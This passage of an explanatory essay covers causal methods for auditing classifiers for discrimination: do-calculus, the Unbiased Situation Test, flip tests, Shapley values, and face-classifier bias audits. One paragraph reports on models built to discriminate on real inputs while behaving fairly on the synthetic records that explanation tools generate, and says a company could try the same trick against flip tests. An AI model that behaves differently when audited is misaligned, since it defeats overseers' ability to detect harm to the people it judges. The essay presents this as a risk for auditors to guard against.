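Then the proof drops the remaining variables that don't directly cause Y. Suppose the graph also includes the education of a person's parents, which affects salary only through the person's own education. Once we have set the person's race and education, changing the parents' education can't affect salary, so the proof can drop that intervention too. This follows from the Markov condition, which makes a variable independent of everything it doesn't affect once we know its direct causes in the graph.

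Only interventions on race and the other direct causes remain. Another rule of do-calculus allows us to exchange setting a variable for observing it if the two would give the same information about Y. Take education. Observing it could mislead us if something else linked it to salary, such as race. But race is already among the variables we hold fixed, and any other common cause can reach salary only through one of its direct causes. A route through suburb stays blocked because suburb is a collider on which we haven't conditioned. So we may replace do(education) with education. The proof makes this exchange for each direct cause in turn, starting with race, and the result for the example is

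P(y | do(race), do(education), do(suburb)) = P(y | race, education)

Under the theorem, the auditor should therefore compare black and white people with the same education and ignore suburb. For the six-person table, this gives the score of −1/3.

### Unrecorded causes and harmless extras

Causal sufficiency rarely holds in practice, because records omit many relevant variables. Corollary 1 relaxes this assumption: the result still holds if the auditor conditions on all the direct causes of Y and nothing else. Unrecorded indirect causes don't invalidate the result, because they can affect salary only through the direct causes, which the auditor holds fixed.

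Problems arise when an unrecorded variable makes something look like a direct cause when it isn't. Xu and colleagues give an abstract example, which we can fill in with invented variables. Suppose that race affects education, education affects the contacts a person makes, and contacts affect whether the person gets a professional certificate. Ambition affects both the certificate and salary. Nobody has recorded contacts or ambition, and employers ignore the certificate. The path is

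race → education → contacts → certificate ← ambition → salary

The certificate is a collider. It predicts salary because ambitious people tend to have one, so the auditor may mistake it for a cause. Conditioning on the certificate alone opens the path between race and salary, but also conditioning on education closes it. The estimate is then unbiased, which is why Xu and colleagues say that some redundancy can be useful.

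Häggström (2016), in *Data-Driven Confounder Selection via Markov and Bayesian Networks*, recounts a similar dispute among medical researchers over whether to control for everything recorded before a treatment. In one of her graphs, an unrecorded variable affects both the treatment and a recorded feature, and another unrecorded variable affects that feature and the outcome. The feature comes before the treatment but is a collider, so controlling for it biases the estimate. This pattern is less of a risk for auditors concerned with race, because few things affect a person's race, but it shows that a variable isn't necessarily safe to control for just because it comes before the treatment.

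Corollary 2 allows the auditor to add indirect causes. If B contains all the direct causes of Y and any number of its indirect causes, then

P(y | do(A = a), do(X = x)) = P(y | A = a, B = b)

An auditor who is unsure whether the parents' education affects salary directly can still include it. This makes the method more practical, since the auditor mainly needs to know which variables come before salary in the causal order and which come after.

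That is far easier than drawing the whole graph. According to *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by largely the same group, placing each of m features before or after the outcome takes m judgements, whereas also ordering the features among themselves takes about m²/2. For a model with 20 features, that is 20 judgements instead of about 200. The auditor still has to know all the direct causes, though, and a regulator's list of legitimate factors might not contain everything that affects pay.

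Cheng and colleagues also give a more general version of the warning about flip tests. In their analysis, an analyst changes one input to a model, keeps the other inputs the same, and averages the change in the prediction over a data set. Suppose there are no unrecorded variables, the model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly, and the data reflect the causal graph faithfully. Then, if none of the inputs is an effect of the outcome, the average change is nonzero exactly when the input directly causes the outcome in the world. This is no longer guaranteed if an effect of the outcome is among the inputs. Their example is a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Raising the sales figure raises the prediction, although ice cream sales don't cause drownings.

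### The Unbiased Situation Test

With representative records, an auditor could apply Corollary 2 by comparing people of different races who share the same causes of salary. The auditor in this scenario has only the model, and the model expects a suburb. Xu and colleagues therefore divide its inputs, apart from the protected attribute, into two sets. B contains the causes of salary in the regulatory policy, and C contains everything else. Their Unbiased Situation Test, or UST, works like this:

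1. Take an audit case and make a copy with the protected attribute flipped.
2. Run the model on both records with every possible combination of values for C.
3. For each of the two records, average the outputs, weighting each combination by how common it is in the population.
4. Subtract one average from the other, and report discrimination if the size of the difference is at least τ.

The averaging step uses the formula

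P(ŷ | A = a, B = b) = Σ_c P(ŷ | A = a, B = b, C = c) P(c)

where ŷ is short for Ŷ = 1. The model supplies the first term in the sum, and a census or similar source supplies P(c). In the salary example, P(c) is the share of the whole population that lives in each suburb, and the formula uses the same shares for both races.

The result can differ from that of a flip test. Suppose, for example, that 60% of people live in suburb A and 40% in suburb B, and that a classifier gives these probabilities of a high salary to people with a given education.

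| | Suburb A | Suburb B | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Black | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Difference | −0.20 | 0 | −0.12 |

A black employee who lives in suburb B complains. A flip test keeps her suburb the same and gives a score of zero. The UST gives 0.48 − 0.60 = −0.12, so with τ = 0.1 it counts her as a victim of discrimination.

The method takes few queries when C is small. With two suburbs, each case takes four queries, and the total work grows in proportion to the number of cases. With ten yes-or-no variables in C, each case would take 2 × 2^10 = 2,048 queries, and the method would also need to know how often each of the 1,024 combinations occurs in the population. In an earlier version of the paper, Xu and colleagues say that needing these frequencies is the main difficulty with their approach, since they may be unavailable and wrong ones would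 make the test wrong.

### Experiments with a known collider

The simplest experiment uses synthetic data, so Xu and colleagues know the true direct effect. In five trials, they estimated the effect with and without conditioning on a collider. The average error was between 0.143 and 0.154 when they conditioned on the collider, and between 0.066 and 0.074 when they left it out, as Corollary 2 recommends. On a scale where 1 is the difference between never and always getting the favourable outcome, leaving out the collider cut the error by about half, from about 15 points to 7.

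The earlier version of the paper gives more detail about a similar experiment with up to 500,000 records. Xu and colleagues drew ten background variables in the same way as Häggström, some from bell curves and others from coin flips, then added a collider C by the formula

C = αY + βA + σ

where α and β are constants and σ is random noise between 0 and 0.01. With so little noise, anyone who knows C and A can work out Y almost exactly. This makes C an unusually strong collider, much more revealing than a real person's suburb would be. In the largest data set, the UST lowered the typical error for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, from 0.407 to 0.338. For naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent of one another within each class, the error went only from 0.342 to 0.338.

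The earlier version also includes an experiment with a collider that occurs in real data. It uses the Adult data set, 48,842 American census records that researchers often use to test classifiers. The protected attribute is sex and the outcome is occupation, while salary is a collider because both sex and occupation affect it. The UST came closer than the flip test to the reference scores for all six classifiers that Xu and colleagues tried, but the improvement varied. The typical error fell from 0.078 to 0.030 for logistic regression and from 0.102 to 0.095 for a neural network.

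For one woman in the file, the flip test got the direction of the effect wrong. Her reference score was 0.071, while the flip test gave −0.055 and the UST gave 0.045. Xu and colleagues also trained a logistic regression model without salary. The flip test's error for that model was 0.034, less than half its error when salary was an input. This is good evidence that salary caused the problem. However, the reference scores are less certain than those in the synthetic data because they come from a causal graph that an algorithm inferred from the same records.

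### Auditing a company's salary model

The main experiment simulates the whole audit. The published version again uses the Adult data, but with race as the protected attribute and salary as the outcome. Xu and colleagues use a graph, citing Nabi and Shpitser, in which education, marital status, working hours and class of worker all affect salary. The census file doesn't record suburbs, so they simulated a suburb for each person as an effect of race and salary. They then trained an imaginary company's models on half of the records.

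Suburb made the models much more accurate.

| Classifier | Accuracy with suburb | Accuracy without suburb |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 89.66% | 81.01% |
| Support vector machine | 89.60% | 80.93% |
| Random forest | 89.81% | 80.86% |
| Neural network | 89.64% | 80.85% |

Only 24.06% of the people earn more than 50,000, so a model that predicted a low salary for everyone would be right about 76% of the time. Using the legitimate factors raises accuracy by 5 points, and adding suburb brings the total gain to nearly 14. A company that cared only about accuracy would therefore use suburb, even though it is a consequence of salary. But the 9-point gain from suburb depends on how strongly the simulation ties suburb to salary, so it is a poor guide to how much a real company would gain.

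The full version of the paper reports that 36.9% of people live in suburb B, but the rule it gives for assigning suburbs can't produce that share. Xu and colleagues say that they followed the procedure of Häggström, who draws her variables at random, so perhaps their program included a random element that they left out of the printed rule. Readers therefore can't rebuild the data from the paper alone, which makes the results harder to check but doesn't show that they are wrong.

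For the audit, they drew ten random samples at each of three sizes, 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% of the records (roughly 50 to 500 people). They used the full population and the causes of recorded salary to determine which people were genuine cases of discrimination. Recall is the share of these genuine cases that a test flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are genuine. The results for the 1% samples were as follows.

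| Classifier | Recall, flip test | Recall, UST | Precision, flip test | Precision, UST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 56.3% | 71.7% | 80.3% | 98.8% |
| Support vector machine | 74.1% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 81.0% |
| Random forest | 57.7% | 65.2% | 86.9% | 98.4% |
| Neural network | 67.9% | 69.2% | 82.8% | 97.2% |

The UST does better in every row, and in the smaller samples too. Its advantage in recall ranges from 15.4 points for the decision tree to 1.3 for the neural network. The neural network's gain is larger in the smaller samples (9.0 points at 0.1% and 3.9 at 0.5%), but the largest samples should give the steadiest estimate.

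About 15% of the people in the data are genuine cases, or about 150 in every 1,000. At the rates in the table, a flip test on the neural network would find about 102 of these and wrongly flag another 21 people. The UST would find about 104 and wrongly flag 3. For this classifier, the UST's advantage is almost entirely that it raises fewer false alarms, and both tests miss nearly a third of the genuine cases. For the decision tree, the UST would find about 23 more genuine cases than the flip test and avoid most of the flip test's false alarms.

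### When the audit cases aren't typical

An auditor with records could delete the suburb column and compare people of different races who share the remaining features. Xu and colleagues call this a data-based audit. They object that the people who ask an authority to investigate are likely to be the ones who were treated unfairly, so the authority's records won't represent the population.

*P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée et al., 2025) reports a similar problem when auditors send a platform queries drawn from a different population than the one it serves. In a test with American data, the fairness estimate was considerably biased whichever state the auditor used as a reference.

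To measure the problem in their own setting, Xu and colleagues changed the proportion of genuine cases in a 1% sample. They label the three versions 0%, 10% and 20%. The paper doesn't explain the 0% label, but it may mean no change from the usual 15%. Recall would be impossible to calculate if the sample contained no genuine cases, so the label can't mean that. The table gives the results for the versions labelled 0% and 20%, in that order.

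| Classifier | Recall, data-based audit | Recall, UST | Precision, data-based audit | Precision, UST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 60.1%, 60.9% | 72.2%, 71.8% | 84.6%, 70.9% | 97.5%, 95.1% |
| Support vector machine | 39.8%, 35.6% | 89.0%, 89.8% | 77.8%, 56.4% | 82.5%, 67.7% |
| Random forest | 39.9%, 39.5% | 65.6%, 65.2% | 78.9%, 61.2% | 97.3%, 94.2% |
| Neural network | 46.1%, 39.4% | 69.8%, 69.4% | 80.6%, 60.0% | 95.0%, 90.1% |

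The data-based audit's precision falls by 14 to 21 points. Xu and colleagues say that the UST keeps a similar level of performance. This is true of its recall and mostly true of its precision, which falls by 15 points for the support vector machine. The steady recall is expected because the UST examines each person separately and takes its weights from the census, so the other people in the sample can't affect the result. A flip test also examines each person separately, so it has the same advantage. This experiment supports querying the model over relying on skewed records, but it doesn't help to choose between the UST and a flip test.

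### Ranking models by fairness

Xu and colleagues also suggest using the audit to choose among models of similar accuracy. They define a correction rate, the share of unfair cases that the test does not flag in the model's predictions, and a reversion rate, the share of fair cases that it does flag. A good model has a high correction rate and a low reversion rate. The random forest did best, with a correction rate of 35.24% and a reversion rate of 1.07%. The support vector machine did worst, at 10.05% and 39.37%.

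That last figure is hard to reconcile with the earlier results. If 15% of people are genuine cases and the test flags 39% of everyone else, fewer than a third of the people it flags can be genuine cases. Yet the reported precision for the support vector machine was about 80%.

The correction rate also equals 1 minus recall. In the comparison with the flip test, the UST had a recall of about 65% for the random forest, so it missed 35% of the discrimination. The ranking of models counts almost the same 35% as discrimination that the random forest has removed.

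## What a flip test on the salary classifier measures

Xu and colleagues distrust the flip test because it holds suburb fixed, and suburb is an effect of salary. That is true of an employee's actual salary, Y, but suburb is one of the causes of the predicted salary, Ŷ, because the classifier uses it as an input. This refutes their argument against the flip test for the classifier's output, but not for actual pay.

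### Suburb as an effect and as an input

Suppose we add the prediction, Ŷ, to the causal graph of race, education, salary and suburb. Race, education and suburb each have an arrow into Ŷ because they are inputs to the classifier. Salary has no arrow into Ŷ because it is not an input.

Theorem 2 tells an auditor to condition on race and the other direct causes of the outcome, and to leave out anything the outcome affects. When the outcome is Y, the only other direct cause is education. When the outcome is Ŷ, the other direct causes are education and suburb, so the theorem gives

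P(ŷ | do(race), do(education), do(suburb)) = P(ŷ | race, education, suburb) = f(race, education, suburb)

A flip test therefore measures exactly the direct effect of race on Ŷ. The audit that Xu and colleagues propose mixes the two outcomes, because it measures Ŷ but conditions on the causes of Y.

Suburb is still a collider between race and salary, so conditioning on it associates the two. But this doesn't distort the effect on Ŷ. Salary can be connected to the prediction only through race, education or suburb, because nothing else about the employee can change the number the program returns, and the auditor holds all three fixed.

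Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make the same distinction more generally. They use separate symbols for a person's true features and the values entered into the algorithm. The two normally match, but an auditor can enter a different suburb without moving anyone or changing anyone's pay. They add that, outside the computer, the predicted attribute may cause the features, as salary affects where people live.

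The effects on Y and Ŷ are sometimes the same. *Mind the Gap* (2024) considers a graph in which the protected attribute and all the other features come before Y. In that graph, the attribute's causal influences on Y are the same as its influences on the best possible estimate of the probability that Y = 1. This result doesn't apply to the salary classifier, because suburb comes after salary.

Even a perfect estimate can lead to decisions with a larger gap between groups than the one that exists in the world. In an example from *Mind the Gap*, the estimate is 0.1 + αx + βw, where x is the protected attribute and w is a mediator. Rounding this estimate to a yes or no raises the direct difference between the groups from α to α/β. If α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, a 5-point gap in the estimate becomes a 10-point gap in the decisions. A company is responsible for the extra 5 points even if it had no part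 in the original 5. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) similarly notes that we can change the prediction Ŷ even though we can't change the outcome Y, at least in the short term.

### The six employees, counted three ways

Xu and colleagues' table of six employees contains all the numbers needed to run their algorithm, although they don't run it on this table. The classifier predicts a high salary for everyone in suburb A and a low salary for everyone in suburb B. Two of the three white employees and one of the three black employees live in suburb A.

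The flip test, as before, gives 0 in both suburbs.

Another approach is to average the predictions for each race over the suburbs where people of that race live:

Black: 1 × 1/3 + 0 × 2/3 = 1/3

White: 1 × 2/3 + 0 × 1/3 = 2/3

The difference is −1/3, which is the disparity that Xu and colleagues set out to detect.

Their printed algorithm uses the suburb shares of the whole population for both races. Three of the six employees live in each suburb, so the shares are 1/2 and 1/2:

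Black: 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

White: 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

| Method | Black | White | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip test, suburb A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flip test, suburb B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over each race's own suburbs | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Average over everyone's suburbs, as printed | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The algorithm as printed therefore misses the discrimination that motivated it. The error is in the weights. The formula is supposed to give P(ŷ | A = a, B = b), the rate of favourable predictions among people of one race and education level. By the law of total probability, that rate is

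P(ŷ | a, b) = Σ_c P(ŷ | a, b, c) P(c | a, b)

The weights have to be the suburb shares among people of that race and education, P(c | a, b). An auditor may use P(c) instead only if suburb is unrelated to race and education, but the example depends on race affecting suburb. The algorithm also lists P(C) as an input, so this isn't a one-line misprint.

Because the printed weights are the same for both races, the score simplifies to

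Σ_c [f(1, b, c) − f(0, b, c)] P(c)

This is an average of flip tests, one for each suburb. If every flip test gives zero, the average is zero too.

The printed score can still differ from the flip test for a particular person. In the earlier example, the score was −0.12 for a black employee in suburb B whose flip test gave zero. All of the −0.12 came from how the classifier would have treated her if she lived in suburb A. The score resembles the marginal direct effect that Grabowicz and colleagues define, except that it holds her education fixed and averages only over suburbs. It is misleading as evidence about her own prediction, because her race made no difference to that prediction.

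### Discrimination in pay and discrimination by the model

Replacing P(c) with P(c | a, b) repairs the formula, if the auditor can find suburb shares broken down by race and education. But the repaired formula measures discrimination in pay. If the classifier reproduces the probabilities in the data, averaging over suburbs with these shares gives P(y | race, education). Under Theorem 2, the difference in this probability between races is the direct effect of race on actual salaries.

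The argument from colliders does show that anyone estimating the effect of race on what people earn must not compare people within a suburb. The main experiment by Xu and colleagues also concerns this effect, since they used the causes of recorded salary to decide who counted as a genuine case of discrimination. Its results are evidence about finding unfair pay in a population, but they don't show which test is better at finding unfair treatment by a model.

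The invented town where race has no effect on pay shows the difference between a direct causal effect and a conditional association. Suppose a company trains a model on data from this town to predict salary from race and suburb. All the white people live in suburb B, but only the high-earning black people do. For residents of suburb B, the model predicts a high salary with probability 1 if they are black and 0.5 if they are white.

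A flip test in suburb B gives 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, which is a real effect. The model gives white residents of B lower scores because they are white. Grabowicz and colleagues warn that when the features include an effect of the outcome, the trained model may use a protected attribute that does not influence the outcome in the world.

The repaired formula gives 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2 for black people, half of whom live in B, and 0.5 × 1 = 1/2 for white people, all of whom live in B. The difference of zero is correct for pay in the town, but an auditor who used it to judge the model would clear software that penalises people for being white. With the six employees, the same formula gives −1/3 for a classifier that doesn't use race.

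The −1/3 still matters to the black employees. It reaches the prediction by two routes:

race → suburb → Ŷ

race → salary → suburb → Ŷ

On the longer route, employers underpay black staff, who then can't afford suburb A, and the classifier predicts low salaries from their addresses. Holding suburb fixed blocks both routes. The gap is therefore a proxy effect. The employees can reasonably object that the company relies on addresses that reflect race, but they can't claim that changing only the recorded race would have raised their predicted salaries.

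An auditor who wants a flip test to include proxies can list them explicitly. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* divides a scorer's inputs into protected proxies and legitimate qualifications, then changes the proxies along with the protected attribute. If suburb is on the list of proxies, the auditor can change a black employee in suburb B into a white employee in suburb A, and the prediction changes from low to high. Someone has to decide whether suburb belongs on the list, and that decision depends on what a company may fairly use, not on whether suburb is a collider.

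### Crediting a feature that the model doesn't use

Researchers who explain predictions have also disagreed about whether to use P(c) or P(c | a, b). Many use Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. Each member's share is the average amount that member adds, over every order in which the team could assemble.

To explain a prediction, we treat the features as the members and the difference between this person's prediction and the average prediction as the winnings. To find out what a feature adds, we need the model's expected output when only some features are known, so we have to fill in the rest. The conditional method draws the missing values from people who share the known features, while the interventional method draws them from the whole population.

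SHAP is the software that made Shapley values popular in machine learning. Its creators, Lundberg and Lee, defined the values by the conditional method but approximated them with the interventional one because it was easier to calculate. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional values are the right ones to use.

The main example is a model with two features and the rule f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which does not use x₂. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always equal. For a person with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the prediction is 1, while the average prediction is 1/2.

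| Known features | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the conditional method, learning x₂ before x₁ raises the expected output by 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, because it reveals x₁. Learning it after x₁ adds nothing. The Shapley value of x₂ is the average:

φ₂ = ½ (1/2 + 0) = 1/4

Under the conditional method, φ₂ is x₁/2 − 1/4 in general, so it is −1/4 for a person with x₁ = x₂ = 0. Under the interventional method, adding x₂ changes nothing, whether it comes before or after x₁, so φ₂ = 0 and the whole difference of 1/2 is attributed to x₁.

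For the six employees, race has the same role as x₂, except that it predicts suburb imperfectly. Consider a black employee in suburb B, whose prediction is 0. Learning that she is black lowers the expected output from the average of 1/2 to 1/3, but if we already know her suburb, learning her race doesn't change it. The conditional value for race averages these two changes, which gives ½ (1/3 − 1/2) = −1/12. For the white employee in the same suburb, who has the same prediction, it is +1/12. The interventional value is zero for both. An auditor who read the conditional values as direct effects would report that race hurt one employee and helped the other, although changing either employee's race would not have changed the prediction.

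In one of their numerical tests, Janzing and colleagues drew four features at random from a data set of smartphone sensor readings, trained a linear model to predict one of them from the other three, and repeated this 1,000 times. They defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average. The interventional values came closer to this than the conditional values did. However, for a linear model that quantity is the interventional Shapley value, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* The test is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks the conditional values measure something worth knowing.

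Chen and colleagues offer better evidence, because they compare the methods on practical tasks. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. For each applicant, they ranked the features by interventional and by conditional Shapley values, then followed each ranking, setting up to ten features to the population average one by one. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more. Conditional Shapley values assign some credit to features that the model barely uses, and changing those features does little to lower an applicant's predicted risk.

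In their other task, Chen and colleagues simulated patients' responses to a drug as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise, and trained a model that tends to pick only a few genes from each correlated group. Ranking genes by their conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by their interventional values. A biologist wants to know about the world (Y) and may not care which model is used, but someone refused by a bank wants to know about the bank's software (Ŷ), so the interventional method suits them better.

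### The case for counting indirect influence

Some researchers think giving credit to a feature that the model doesn't use is an advantage. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes the view that a feature has influence if the model's other inputs contain information about it. On this view, a lender who judges people by neighbourhood is using race even if race isn't in the file.

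Chen and colleagues show how this could help an audit. They trained a model on 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, but its conditional values were still nonzero because it is correlated with the features they kept. An auditor could look for a deliberately excluded protected attribute in the same way, although Chen and colleagues note that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can also find proxies.

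A serious drawback of the conditional method is that the credit a feature gets depends on which columns the auditor includes. Kumar and colleagues prove this for duplicated features. Suppose we add a third column to the example above, always equal to the other two. The method then divides the 1/2 among three features, and the value for x₂ falls from 1/4 to 1/6, although no prediction changes. If x₂ is race, adding another proxy to the file makes race seem a third less influential. Conditional values may alert an auditor to a proxy, but they measure its harm poorly.

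Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, object to both interventional and conditional Shapley values. They argue that interventional values represent only direct effects, so they give no credit to a root cause that acts only through other features. Conditional values include indirect effects but can't distinguish them from correlation. If season affects temperature and temperature affects bicycle rentals, season deserves some credit for a prediction based on temperature. The conditional method would give season the same credit if a third factor caused both season and temperature.

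Their alternative fills in the unknown features according to how they would change if someone set the known ones, and reports direct and indirect contributions separately. For the black employee in suburb B, race would have a direct contribution of 0 and an indirect contribution of −1/12, assuming race affects suburb. This describes her situation better than either other method, but it requires knowing how the features affect one another, which an auditor with access only to the model may not know.

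Work from 2026 hasn't settled the dispute, but the interventional method is now the usual default. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops confidence intervals for conditional Shapley values and notes that recent releases of widely used software have adopted the interventional method. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, recommend interventional values as the default for tree-based models of tabular data. They suggest also discussing conditional values when features are structurally related, for example when one column is a function of another.

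Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) argue in *Null importance* that no definition of importance is correct for every purpose, and that researchers should first specify what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant. By their definitions, race is functionally irrelevant to the salary classifier's predictions for the six employees, because changing it never changes the output, but it is statistically relevant, because the predictions differ by race.

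Rankings of features by either method have a different problem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public data sets they surveyed. A credit model might rely mainly on income after one training run and on the ratio of debt to income after another, so an audit that ranks proxies could reach a different conclusion each time. Conditional values don't solve this when the correlated features have equal causal effects. The problem matters less for a complaint about one past decision, because the auditor can run a flip test on the saved model that made it.

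### Records of people who don't exist

The main objection to the interventional method also applies to flip tests. Changing one feature alone can produce a record that no real person could have. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model whose third input is always the product of the first two. If an auditor changes the third and keeps the others, the model is given a combination that never occurred in training. Its output then depends on how it extrapolates, which may have little to do with what it learned from the data.

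The refused woman in the invented town is in this position, because she lives outside suburb B and no white people do. Two different models could fit the town's data perfectly. One is a decision tree that predicts a low salary for everyone outside B and considers race only inside it. The other is the linear formula

−0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if black) + 1 × (1 if in suburb B)

| Resident | Decision tree | Linear formula |
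|---|---|---|
| White, in B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Black, in B | 1 | 1 |
| Black, outside B | 0 | 0 |
| White, outside B (nobody) | 0 | −0.5 |

The tree and the formula agree on all 200 residents. The flip test for the woman gives 0 − 0 = 0 with the tree and 0 − (−0.5) = +0.5 with the formula. A probability cannot be −0.5, so the second result comes from extrapolation.

How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. The +0.5 is worthless as evidence of what the model learned about race and pay, but it is an accurate measure of how the software would treat a white applicant from outside B. The company would be using that output if such a person applied. The law's comparator can also be hypothetical. Even so, an auditor should check whether a flipped record resembles any real applicant, and rely on it less if it doesn't.

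Unrealistic records also let companies cheat. Kumar and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which researchers built models that discriminated on realistic records but behaved differently on the unrealistic ones that one version of SHAP generates, so the resulting explanations made the models look fair. A company could try the same trick against a flip test if its software could recognise flipped records. The trick fails when the flipped record is identical to a real applicant's, because the software would then have to treat that applicant fairly too.

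An auditor can avoid impossible records by flipping the protected attribute and also updating the features that depend on it. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) tests decision-making programs this way and counts a case as discriminatory if the outcome changes. For example, an auditor who changed a man's sex to female would also change "husband" to "wife". That update seems harmless, but if the auditor also updated salary or suburb, the test would measure indirect effects too.

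*FlipTest* (2019) replaces the flipped record with a realistic member of the other group. It uses optimal transport, a method that converts one group's distribution of features into another's with the least total change. With the six employees, this would match the black employee in suburb A to a white employee in A, and one black employee in suburb B to the white employee in B. It would have to match the other black employee in B to the remaining white employee, who lives in A. Only that last match changes the prediction, so the method finds that one of the three black employees is affected, which reproduces the gap of 1/3. But the two black employees in suburb B have identical records, so nothing in the data determines which of them is the affected one.

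## Face classifiers: skin colour, hair length and two audits that disagree

An auditor can change the race in an employee's record by editing one entry, but skin colour in a photograph affects thousands of pixels, which also depend on the lighting and the camera. The best-known audit of face software therefore compared error rates across photographs of different people. Researchers who later changed one visible feature at a time reached a different conclusion about what caused the errors.

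The software in dispute classifies a face as "man" or "woman". Here, let A = 1 for darker skin and A = 0 for lighter skin. Y is the gender that people see in the picture, Ŷ is the classifier's output, and E = 1 if the classifier makes an error (Ŷ ≠ Y).

### Error rates for 1,270 parliamentarians

For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale. Buolamwini and Gebru counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker. In April and May 2017, they ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

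| Error rate | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

(The paper defines these rates as one minus the positive predictive value, which would make them the share of a given answer that is wrong. The group sizes fit only if they are the share of each group that the software misclassified.)

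The overall error rates, between 6.3% and 12.1%, conceal most of this. Among women, the conditional association between skin colour and error is

P(E = 1 | A = 1, woman) − P(E = 1 | A = 0, woman)

which comes to 19.1 points for Microsoft, 28.5 for Face++ and 27.6 for IBM.

One possible explanation for the gap was picture quality, since the European portraits tended to be sharper and to vary less in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, where members of parliament have many skin types and their portraits are similar in resolution to the European ones. Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so the zero error rate for that group is a rough estimate, but picture quality clearly doesn't explain the whole gap. They also warned that darker skin alone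 might not be responsible, because it could go together with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the classifiers' training data.

### A thousand sets of eight faces

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues studied bias experimentally. They used StyleGAN2, a program that converts a list of random numbers, z, into a realistic face. Small changes to z produce small changes to the face, so moving z in the right direction can gradually darken the skin or lengthen the hair. To find these directions, they generated 5,000 random faces, paid people to rate them, and fitted linear models that predict the ratings from z.

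The directions overlapped at first, and shortening a face's hair also made it look more masculine. To separate the two, they adjusted the hair direction, v, until

v · n = 0

where n is the direction in which predicted gender changes fastest. Moving along the adjusted v changes the hair but leaves the predicted gender where it was.

They then made 1,000 sets of eight faces. Each set covers every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance, with other features held as constant as the generator allowed. Online workers rated these 8,000 faces and the first 5,000. Five people answered each of eight questions about every face, including its age, its make-up and whether the picture looked fake, which gives 13,000 × 8 × 5 = 520,000 ratings. They used these ratings to label the faces, so a face generated as a woman counted as a man if the raters saw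 a man.

Removing faces that looked fake or ambiguous left 5,713. Balakrishnan and colleagues then removed children and teenagers, because the parliamentarians are all adults, and kept 5,335. At most 666 of the 1,000 sets can have survived intact, so the remaining faces no longer match exactly. To adjust for this, they fitted a regression:

log [P(E = 1) / P(E = 0)] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₇x₁₇

Each x records whether a face has a feature, such as dark skin, and its β estimates how much that feature changes the log odds of an error when the other features stay the same. A β measures a direct effect only if the raters recorded every relevant feature, and it excludes any influence that runs through a mediator in the regression.

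### The same classifiers, two answers

Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two classifiers of the same design, one on photographs of celebrities and the other on FairFace, a more racially balanced collection. On their own copy of the parliamentarians' portraits, both classifiers did significantly worse on darker-skinned women, as in *Gender Shades*. On the generated faces, skin colour had a negligible effect on errors, but hair length, age, facial hair, make-up and gender all had significant effects. The classifiers did worse on women with short hair than on women with longer hair.

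These are effects on errors, but for skin colour they are also effects on the classifier's answer, Ŷ. The classifier is wrong about a woman's face exactly when it answers "man", so if darkening her skin doesn't change the error, it doesn't change Ŷ either. The same isn't true of gender, because turning a female face into a male one is supposed to change the answer.

The audits probably disagree because darker-skinned women in the six parliaments tended to have short hair and lighter-skinned women tended to have long hair. Suppose a classifier does not use skin colour and misclassifies 25% of short-haired women and 5% of long-haired women (invented figures).

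| | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 20 errors in 80 (25%) | 5 errors in 20 (25%) |
| Long hair | 1 error in 20 (5%) | 4 errors in 80 (5%) |
| All | 21 errors in 100 (21%) | 9 errors in 100 (9%) |

An audit by skin colour alone finds a 12-point gap, although darkening or lightening any woman's skin would change nothing. The causal graph is

skin colour ← region of origin → hair length → Ŷ

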